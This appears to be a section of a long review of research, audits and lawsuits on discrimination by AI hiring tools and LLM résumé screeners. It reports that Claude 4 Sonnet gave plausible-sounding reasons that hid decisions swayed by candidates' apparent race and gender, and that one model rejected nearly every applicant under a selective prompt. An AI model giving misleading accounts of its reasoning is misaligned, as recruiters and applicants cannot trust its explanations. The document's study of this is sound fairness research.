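Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on selection. Any common difference between the scores of minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100. When they forced models to choose between two résumés, the selection-rate ratio was an alarming 0.39, but the disparity disappeared when they allowed ties. Seven of the nine models then declared a tie at least 94% of the time. Forced choices cannot fully explain the Singapore results, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties. The studies also used different models, groups and clues, and the Singapore clues were deliberately stereotypical. There is therefore much stronger evidence that models can infer a candidate's group from a redacted résumé than that these inferences change who gets an interview.

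### Separating qualifications from proxies

These experiments give every group the same qualifications. Real applicants differ, and an employer who finds a gap needs to know how much of it comes from qualifications. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, built 60,884 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that education, experience, names and home states varied with gender, race and age roughly as they do in the workforce. They then divided each gap in scores into three parts:

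total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The qualifications are education and years of experience, and the proxies are name and state. The researchers estimate the effect through qualifications by asking how the average score would change if women had the education and experience they would have had as men, with everything else unchanged.

If women lose three points because they have less experience but gain three because the model favours women, average scores are equal and an impact ratio would show nothing wrong. Direct and indirect effects cancelled out like this in 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected trait. In 53 of the 120, both qualifications and proxies had a significant effect.

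In 80 of the combinations, the résumé did not state the applicant's gender or race or include a photograph. Yu and colleagues still found a direct effect in 49 of them and conclude that removing explicit demographic information does not prevent discrimination. But the résumés still had names, so this did not test the effect of removing names. The word "direct" is also misleading, because a model that sees only a résumé can respond to gender only through something on the page. The researchers merged variables with many values into broader categories before estimating the effects, so some of a name's influence may have been counted as part of the direct effect.

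Adding a synthetic photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. This is a practical reason to leave photographs off, whatever the label means.

Yu and colleagues treat the effect that operates through qualifications as potentially lawful, but their method cannot show that a job needs ten years of experience rather than five. They acknowledge that the features that count as qualifications depend on the job and the law.

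### Telling the model not to discriminate

Earlier studies had found that telling models to ignore race and gender nearly eliminated gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this still worked when the prompt looked more like one an employer would write. They used real information technology résumés and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The models decided whether to interview each candidate.

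The researchers tried four instructions, from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness. One prohibited both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them. With a simple prompt, all four open-weight models had gaps of about two percentage points or less.

The researchers then kept the instructions and added a company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its public careers page. Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 points to 11. When the text came from Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the experiments, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

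Part of the increase may come from models becoming more selective. Mistral approved 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one, and a small preference changes more decisions when fewer candidates pass easily. But if candidates' scores follow a bell curve, this greater selectivity would widen a gap of 2 percentage points to less than 4. The preference stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity, so that language doesn't explain the increase either.

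Asking the three commercial models for brief reasoning before the answer removed the gap. The gap returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. When Tan and colleagues also asked for a short explanation before each verdict, the average gap between groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points, with no consistent pattern across models.

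The explanations did not reveal the bias. With a less selective instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and it never mentioned either as a reason. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, citing long experience and leadership. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing a mostly military background and an outdated format. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would probably find it reasonable.

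These models date from 2024 and 2025. The later audits that found small gaps mostly used simple prompts, so they do not show that the problem has been fixed in newer models.

### Removing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information instead of telling the model to ignore it. At each layer, an LLM represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Earlier research had found that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in these lists, so that moving along it makes the text look more male or more female to the rest of the model. The researchers removed that information in four steps:

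1. They gave the model invented texts about people of different races and genders, and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's. They divided each number in the result by its usual spread, so that highly variable numbers would not dominate, and rescaled the list to length 1. This gave a direction, u.
3. They measured how far along u each group's average lay and took the midpoint, b.
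4. While the model read résumés, they moved every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose the two groups' averages lie at 2 and 6 along u, so the midpoint is 4. If u is (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (5, 5) lies at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is 3 past the midpoint. The edit therefore subtracts 3u, which gives (3.2, 2.6) and puts the activation at 4. Every activation ends up at the same point along u, while differences in other directions remain. The researchers did this for race and gender, at every layer and for every piece of text.

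The remaining gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on anonymised résumés that mentioned only an alumni network. Before the edit, models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had found the race direction using other texts about other people, so the edit's success here suggests that the models were responding to race itself and not just to particular names or the colleges' prestige. The experiment cannot show whether the models learned this in pretraining or post-training.

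The experiment gives less evidence about the quality of selection. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, but MMLU does not measure whether a model can pick a good engineer. In the realistic setting, the edit also raised the approval rate of one model, Gemma 3 12B, from 53.5% to 67%. Closing the gap between groups cannot explain this rise, because even if the gap had been 12 points, the favoured group's approval rate before the edit would have been only about 60%. The model became more lenient, and the experiment did not measure whether the extra candidates deserved an interview.

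This edit also requires access to the model's activations, which employers don't have when they rent a model through an ordinary commercial service.

### Rebalancing the training records

Developers can change an employer's records before training a model on them. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) tested this by giving successful minority applicants more weight in the training data until the data had a chosen impact ratio. The table shows the average results for models that used applicants' self-reports and selected half of the applicants.

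| Training data | Impact ratio in the model's selections, minority to white | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.736 | 0.568 |
| Ratio of 0.6 | 0.724 | 0.564 |
| Ratio of 1.0 | 0.768 | 0.560 |
| Ratio of 1.2 | 0.807 | 0.554 |
| Ratio of 1.4 | 0.854 | 0.544 |

Equalising the success rates in the training records raised the model's ratio only from 0.736 to 0.768, and the ratio passed 0.8 only when the training data favoured minority applicants. If unequal success rates were the whole cause, equalising them should have brought the ratio close to 1, so most of the gap probably came from differences in the self-reports, which rebalancing does not change. Accuracy fell slightly, and if the recorded outcomes were biased, some of that fall was only reduced agreement with the bias.

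Another approach is to add counterfactual examples. The developer copies every record, changes the applicant's gender in the copy and keeps the outcome. At the invented employer whose managers hired 60% of able men and 40% of able women, the enlarged data would contain 280 hires among 500 able people of each gender. A model trained on gender and ability would score able men and able women at 0.56 and advance them all.

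But half of the women listed a women's club. If the copies change only the gender, able people who list the club still have a hiring rate of 40%, and a model that also uses the club as an input will reject them. The result is the same as deleting gender from the original records. The copies help these women only if the developer also removes or swaps the club, which requires knowing that the club is a proxy for gender.

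### Rewarding unfamiliar candidates

Li and colleagues left the records alone and changed what the model was trying to achieve. Their bonus for uncertainty measures how far an applicant's features are from the average, giving more weight to features that vary little in the training data. For a single feature, it is

bonus = 1.96 × distance from the average / √(sum of squared distances in the training data)

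Suppose 50 of 1,000 past interviewees studied theatre. A new theatre graduate gets a bonus of 0.27, and anyone else gets about 0.01. With a 10% predicted chance of being hired, the theatre graduate scores 0.37 and outranks a non-theatre applicant with a 25% chance, who scores 0.26. Once the firm has interviewed 4,000 people, 200 of them theatre graduates, the bonus falls to about 0.14. If the predictions have not changed, the theatre graduate now scores 0.24 and ranks below the other applicant.

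Li and colleagues also used the firm's data to compare the bonus with hiding race and gender from the model and with imposing a quota.

| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Conventional model with a quota | About 19% | About 10% |
| Model with the bonus | 24.3% | 27% |
| Model with the bonus, without race or gender | 14% | Slightly below 27% |

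Hiding race and gender removed much of the gain for Black and Hispanic applicants, but their share was still larger than it was under recruiters. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Being Asian had reduced these applicants' bonuses because most applicants were Asian. With race hidden, their less common education and work histories made them look more unusual.

The quota required the people selected to match the demographic makeup of the applicant pool. Li and colleagues attribute its poor result to timing, because it had to fill its places from each batch of 100 applicants even when a better candidate from the same group might apply later. The change in group shares alone cannot explain the result. About 26% of interviewees would have been hired even if none of the Black and Hispanic interviewees had been, and everyone else had done as well as under the conventional model. The comparison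 is therefore evidence against this rigid quota, but only weak evidence about whether greater diversity lowers the share of interviewees hired.

One comparison of the bonus model with the conventional model used only applicants who had been interviewed, so it did not require guessing how rejected applicants would have done. It looked at the top quarter of these applicants chosen by each model. The firm hired 14% of those whom only the bonus model chose and 10% of those whom only the conventional model chose. In addition, if Black and Hispanic applicants had performed badly, their share of the bonus model's choices should have fallen over the 16 months of the simulation, but it did not. However, the model could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had also interviewed, which slowed any correction.

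### Whether correcting by group is lawful

Some of these remedies use race or sex to reduce a gap between groups. Critics object that this is disparate treatment, which Title VII forbids whichever group it harms. A 1991 amendment also bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

The Supreme Court applied the general ban in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates. The Court ruled this unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

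Defenders of correction reply that changing a model before anyone applies differs from changing a person's result. They add that an employer can be liable for disparate impact if it refuses to adopt an equally useful alternative with less disparate impact. In *Ricci*, the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. On this view, choosing training records is part of designing the test. The same finished model then scores every applicant, and nobody loses a score they have already earned.

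This reply works best for rebalanced records, because the finished model does not need anyone's race as an input. It works less well for the version of Li and colleagues' model that includes race, in which two applicants with identical careers can receive different bonuses, a problem the version without race avoids. It works worst for a quota, which reserves interviews by group. Karvonen and Marks's edit uses racial labels to find the direction, but then applies the same rule to everyone and reduces the influence of race.

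The objection still has some force against rebalancing. A developer who picks training records by race to change who gets selected is acting because of race, even if race is not an input to the model. *Ricci* concerned a written exam and does not settle how courts should treat a model's training data.

Employers have more legal freedom to correct the penalties for disabled and older applicants. The 1991 ban on adjusting scores does not mention disability or age. The Americans with Disabilities Act does not let people without disabilities claim that an employer discriminated against them for not having one, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that the federal age-discrimination law allows employers to favour older workers over younger ones. Karvonen and Marks suggest extending their method to other protected traits, but they tested it only on race and gender.

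## Evidence from systems in use and the recruiters who use them

Most experiments on hiring software use invented or altered applications. Evidence about real applicants is much scarcer because employers and software suppliers rarely release their records. The records also have large gaps. One supplier did not know the race of 60% of its applicants or the gender of 52%, and applicants seldom tell an employer about a disability.

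### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers may use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess applicants for a job in the city only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool.

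The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), requires impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. It doesn't require them for disability or age, so an audit can comply without testing for the penalties that experiments on language models have found for disabled and older applicants. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law doesn't cover software that searches for people who have not yet applied.

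A bad result has no automatic consequence. An employer whose software has an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

If the software gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, regardless of where the employer sets the cut-off. This can hide a gap. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves, and one group averages a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The impact ratio is 0.84 with a cut-off at the higher group's median, but 0.69 with a cut-off that only the top tenth of that group passes.

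### What the published ratios show

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The city keeps no public register, and the search took hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits, and 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together.

An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386. The two results are compatible. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one.

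Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. They calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

lowest possible rate = selected / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest possible rate = (selected + unknown applicants) / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

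Suppose an employer selected 50 of 100 applicants it knew to be Black and 60% of white applicants. The reported ratio of the two selection rates is 0.83. Now suppose the employer doesn't know the race of another 100 applicants, and all of them are Black. The true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the 100 were selected, to 75%, if all were. The ratio could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.25. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The share falls to 28% if the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones.

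Some audits contain no information about real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too few records, and some auditors generated the scores at random.

### Missing reports and weak enforcement

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits in autumn 2023 as a job-seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice about the software.

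The 18 audits amount to 5% of the employers, but this is not a compliance rate, because outsiders don't know which employers the law covers. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. Two employers could use the same model, and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

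An employer with a bad result also has a reason not to publish it. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. They also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below the four-fifths threshold. The published ratios are therefore probably better than those of hiring software in general.

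In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

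The department accepted most of the recommendations and now has a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities. Tougher enforcement should make more audits public, but it will not extend them to cover disability or age.

### Gaps that disappear in the average

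Under the New York rules, an audit can pool data from several employers and from quite different jobs. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the software was used for.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all scored by one supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The training label was in effect whether someone already worked there, so a high score meant that an applicant played like the existing staff.

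Over all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The ratio for every other racial group was also above 0.8. But US guidelines apply the 0.8 threshold to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 136 (17.6%) had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. Correcting for the number of tests reduces that share to 10.6%, compared with 0.5% for white applicants. About 26% of applications from Black applicants, and 15% of those from Asian applicants, went to positions where the models had an adverse impact on their own group.

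In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains the pattern using a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The model might recommend 60% of white applicants for both types of job, but 80% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 40% for finance jobs. If each group sends equal numbers of applicants to both types of job, the overall recommendation rate is 60% for both groups, but the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate in finance is 0.67.

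The games contained no names, colleges or career histories, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from every model before using it, but gaps still appeared. Their legality depends on whether the games predict job performance, which Bommasani and colleagues did not measure. Showing that the training examples caused the gaps would also require evidence that the gaps were larger where the chosen employees included few Black people.

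The records also provide the first large-scale evidence of systemic exclusion by software in use. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average, so if each decision had been independent, only about one person in 6,000 would have been turned down for all ten. One reason for the higher actual rate is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone at every employer they tried. Some employers also shared the same model.

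Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with the experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which rejections by different employers looked independent. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the software. Kline and colleagues used fictitious applicants with similar qualifications, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ more, so even unrelated recruiters would turn down some of the same people. When Bommasani and colleagues simulated every applicant applying for every job, each person got at least one recommendation.

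### Filters that need no training data

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) followed candidates through a whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Its staff turned each vacancy into search terms, ran them on a commercial platform called TalentClue and picked a shortlist from the results. The records cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022.

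Men and women had almost the same results overall. For jobs with mid-range salaries, however, women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 times men's, and women aged 46 to 55 had a ratio of 0.77. The overall gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. No one aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Their complete absence looks more like the result of a rule, a filter or a fault in the records than of a mild preference.

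These figures cannot show what the software contributed. The staff kept no record of why they chose search terms or candidates, and TalentClue did not disclose how its matching worked. The data also do not include candidates' qualifications or work experience, so some of the gaps may reflect differences in these. Galdón-Clavell's company, Eticas, conducts audits of this kind and has an interest in showing that narrower audits miss problems.

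TalentClue let staff filter candidates by age and gender. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, found similar features when it audited suppliers of recruitment software. Its report, *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024), describes some tools that let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics and others that guessed gender and ethnicity from details such as a candidate's name. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted nearly all of them in full. It was checking the use of personal data, so its findings do not show how often candidates from each group passed screening.

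A recruiter who uses a filter to exclude everyone over 50 discriminates without any biased training data. Guessing candidates' traits is a poor way to check for bias because the guesses are often wrong. New York does not allow guessed traits in its audits.

### Eightfold's comparison with general LLMs

Eightfold sells a model called Match Score that rates how well a candidate fits a job. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), four of its employees compared Match Score with nine general LLMs on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. They removed names and other personal details from the résumés and counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above the model's median.

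Accuracy in the table is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Successful candidates are those who got an on-site interview, an offer or the job. The other columns give the lowest impact ratio for any group.

| Model | Accuracy | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
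| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that the LLMs have an inherent bias, but the data do not establish this, because equal selection rates are a different test from equal treatment of equally qualified people. Software that treats equally qualified people alike will still select groups at different rates if the groups' qualifications differ, as with the employer that required a billing certificate. In that case, equal rates can mean that the software holds the better-qualified group to a higher standard.

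With the names removed, the racial gaps must have come from the rest of the résumé. They could reflect real differences in qualifications, or proxies for race such as the applicant's college or wording. Telling these explanations apart would require résumés matched on qualifications.

The lowest ratio, GPT-4o's 0.774, is also easy to misread. It compares Native American candidates with Asian ones, and the model selected 59.3% and 76.6% of them respectively. It selected 65.9% of Black candidates and 68.5% of white ones, a ratio of 0.96.

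The accuracy test favours Eightfold's model, Match Score, because it treated employers' decisions as the correct answers, and Match Score was trained on earlier hiring data while the LLMs were not. The pairings came from an audit of Eightfold's own system, so some employers may also have seen its scores before deciding whom to interview. Eightfold's commercial interest and the age of the LLMs, which date from 2024 and 2025, are reasons not to apply the ranking to products on sale now. Still, Match Score is an example of a model trained on hiring records that selects racial groups at nearly equal rates.

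### Field experiments

Cowgill's experiment with software engineers is not the only one to use random assignment at a working employer.

In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by a recruiter, and more of them started work and were still there after 30 days. They also reported gender discrimination by the interviewer about half as often, though these reports reflect how applicants felt they were treated and don't show whether women and men had equal chances of an offer. Because the AI only conducted interviews, the experiment provides little evidence about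 bias in software that scores people.

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci tested scoring more directly in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2023), with two experiments on recruitment in technology. In one, they varied whether applicants expected an AI or a person to assess them. Women were less likely than men to complete their applications, but the gap was smaller when applicants expected an AI. Their survey suggests that women expected less bias from an AI. In the other experiment, evaluators rated women lower than men when they could not see the AI's scores. This difference disappeared when evaluators were shown the scores.

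In some comparisons, using AI more than doubled women's share of the top applicants. Avery and colleagues calculate that their tool would have had to be substantially biased against women to put fewer of them among the top applicants than recruitment without AI did. These results are for gender in one male-dominated industry and may not carry over to disability or age.

### Whether a person really makes the final decision

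The evaluators in that experiment changed their ratings after seeing the AI's scores, which helped women because the scores were fairer than the evaluators' own ratings. The same influence can hurt women when the scores are less fair. This matters for the common defence that hiring software only gives advice and a person makes the decision. Workday, for example, argues that its customers make the hiring decisions.

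Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and two colleagues tested how people respond to biased advice in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 participants to choose candidates for 16 occupations. The résumés were of similar quality, but names and memberships suggested the candidates were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. In some rounds, participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI programmed to favour one racial group.

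Participants chose candidates from each group at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI favoured a group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some biased recommendations swayed even people who thought the advice was poor or unimportant.

An implicit association test measures how quickly someone links a race with high or low status. When participants took one before choosing, they became 13% more likely to pick candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, a modest improvement compared with the AI's influence.

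The participants had little to lose by following the AI, because the candidates were about equally good and nobody had to work with the person they chose. Recruiters who see real differences between applicants may resist it more. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work in which people ranked in the bottom half by software still reached the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time when there were fewer applications to read. But overruling the software does not always improve hiring. Roy and colleagues cite 2018 research in which managers' exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations were associated with shorter stays in the job.

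The number of applications is a more basic problem for the defence. Positions in the pymetrics data attracted an average of 2,404 applications each, and a recruiter is unlikely to have read the roughly 1,000 that the models advised against.

Using a human reviewer can also take an employer outside Local Law 144, since the law does not apply if the software's score counts no more than other factors. Wilson and Caliskan's participants were free to ignore the software's recommendations, but their choices still followed its bias. An employer that relies on its recruiters' judgement could test that judgement by hiding the recommendations for a random sample of applications, including some from the bottom of the list, and seeing whether the recruiters choose differently.

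## Complaints, lawsuits and abandoned systems

Critics of hiring software repeatedly cite the same few cases, which establish very different things. Amazon abandoned its tool before any court examined it. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid a settlement over software that had not been trained on data. The other cases are allegations, mostly about software that scores or matches applications rather than generative AI.

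### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the project based on accounts from five people familiar with it. The models learned from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the models did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. They marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They also favoured verbs such as "executed", which were more common on men's résumés.

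A chess club has nothing to do with programming, so the penalty is hard to explain unless the models learned it from the records. How they learned it is less clear, because Dastin does not report what outcome they were trained to predict. If they predicted whom Amazon hired, the penalty suggests that women with such résumés had been hired less often than similar men. If they scored résumés by their resemblance to past ones, a shortage of women among past applicants was enough to produce the penalty, even if every manager had been fair. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), assumes that the tool scored résumés this second way.

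Amazon's engineers made the programs neutral to the terms they had found, but could not rule out that the models would sort candidates by gender in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the programs often recommended unqualified people. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a reprint of the Reuters story, describes the results as almost random.

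Accounts differ on whether Amazon ever used the tool. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* treats it as a system in use. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. Nobody has identified a woman who lost a job because of it. The case is good evidence that a model can learn a gender penalty from an employer's records, but it is almost no help in estimating how many people such penalties harm. The tool also predates generative AI.

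### A fixed age limit at iTutorGroup

The EEOC's case against iTutorGroup involved a program much simpler than AI, though it often appears in lists of AI discrimination cases. The company hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC's 2022 lawsuit, the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and the software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants.

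One applicant exposed the rule by applying twice with the same details but different birth dates. Only the application with the later birth date got an interview. This was in effect a correspondence experiment with a single pair of applications, which was enough because the rule was fixed. A single pair would be much weaker evidence against a model whose scores change between runs.

iTutorGroup settled in August 2023 for $365,000 and denied wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the facts. If the EEOC was right, a person chose the age limits and the software applied them, which is disparate treatment and has no connection with training data.

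### Whether Workday answers for its customers' hiring

*Mobley v. Workday* is a much broader challenge. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and process applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday and been turned down every time. He complained to the EEOC in June 2021, and the agency dismissed his charge in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers.

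His first complaint failed. According to the law firm Proskauer (2024), the court found in January 2024 that his own experience did not show a broad disparity, and that it was unclear whose use of the software he objected to. Judge Rita Lin let him amend the complaint, and most of the amended version was allowed to proceed.

The law forbids discrimination by an employer or by "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that a software company can be such an agent if employers delegate a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting applicants. The maker of a spreadsheet program would not be an agent merely because an employer used the program to sort applicants by birth date, since the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

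Lin's main argument was that someone has to be responsible. Suppose a supplier secretly designs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it don't know, so they have no intention to discriminate. If the law did not cover the supplier, nobody would be liable for deliberate discrimination.

At this stage of a case, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. The ruling therefore did not find that Workday discriminates, or even that it is an agent. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them, but she allowed the disparate impact claims to continue.

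In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action against Workday for applicants aged 40 and over. People must opt in to a collective action, and preliminary approval only means that the parties must notify those who might want to join. Workday objected that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software since September 2020, and that hundreds of millions of people might qualify. More than 15,000 people have joined.

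Their age claim depends on whether the federal age-discrimination law lets job applicants, and not just employees, bring disparate-impact claims. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that it does not. Lin disagreed in March 2026, partly because the EEOC has long read the law as covering applicants, as HR Dive (2026) reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still reverse the March ruling later, and the age claim could then fail whatever the software did.

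### What Workday's tools learned from

The plaintiffs' claim about training data in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) is close to the theory that models copy past hiring. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes their allegation that the algorithms learn only from a company's "incumbent employees", which lets the software build a workforce like the existing one. The allegation concerns the Workday Assessment Connector, which the plaintiffs link to tests by pymetrics. They also allege that the Connector can detect when an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them.

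The plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September 2026 to let the case proceed as a class action. They still argue that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Workday disputes this and told HR Dive that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" traits such as race, age or disability. It also told the court that the Connector is only a bridge to other companies' AI features, but offered no evidence for this at the time.

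A tool trained on existing staff could still use a college or graduation year as a proxy, so the statement to HR Dive does not rebut the allegation.

But the allegation fits some of Workday's tools less well than others. Candidate Skills Match extracts the skills from a vacancy and from an application, compares them and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. This does not obviously require training on data about an employer's current staff. The tool could still be biased, for example if it recognises skills less reliably when applicants describe them in unusual words, but that would be a different fault and would need a different remedy.

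The plaintiffs' theory describes pymetrics better than it describes Workday. Pymetrics' models learned to distinguish current employees from other people, and Bommasani and colleagues found that some of these models recommended far fewer Black applicants for particular jobs. This makes the allegation plausible as a description of what such training can do, but it doesn't show what Workday's own features do.

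By November 2026 the dispute had moved to three features. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a small news site's summary of the court filings, names them as Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. The Assessment Connector is not among them. Workday says that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data. If so, proof that one feature learned from a biased workforce would not establish that the others did. All three match or rate applications, and the case is not about generative AI.

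### Gaps in employment as a sign of illness

One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, has survived cancer and has asthma. In March 2026 Lin dismissed her disability claim because the complaint contained no facts about how Workday's software would discriminate against people with physical disabilities. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, doubted that screening tools could detect either condition.

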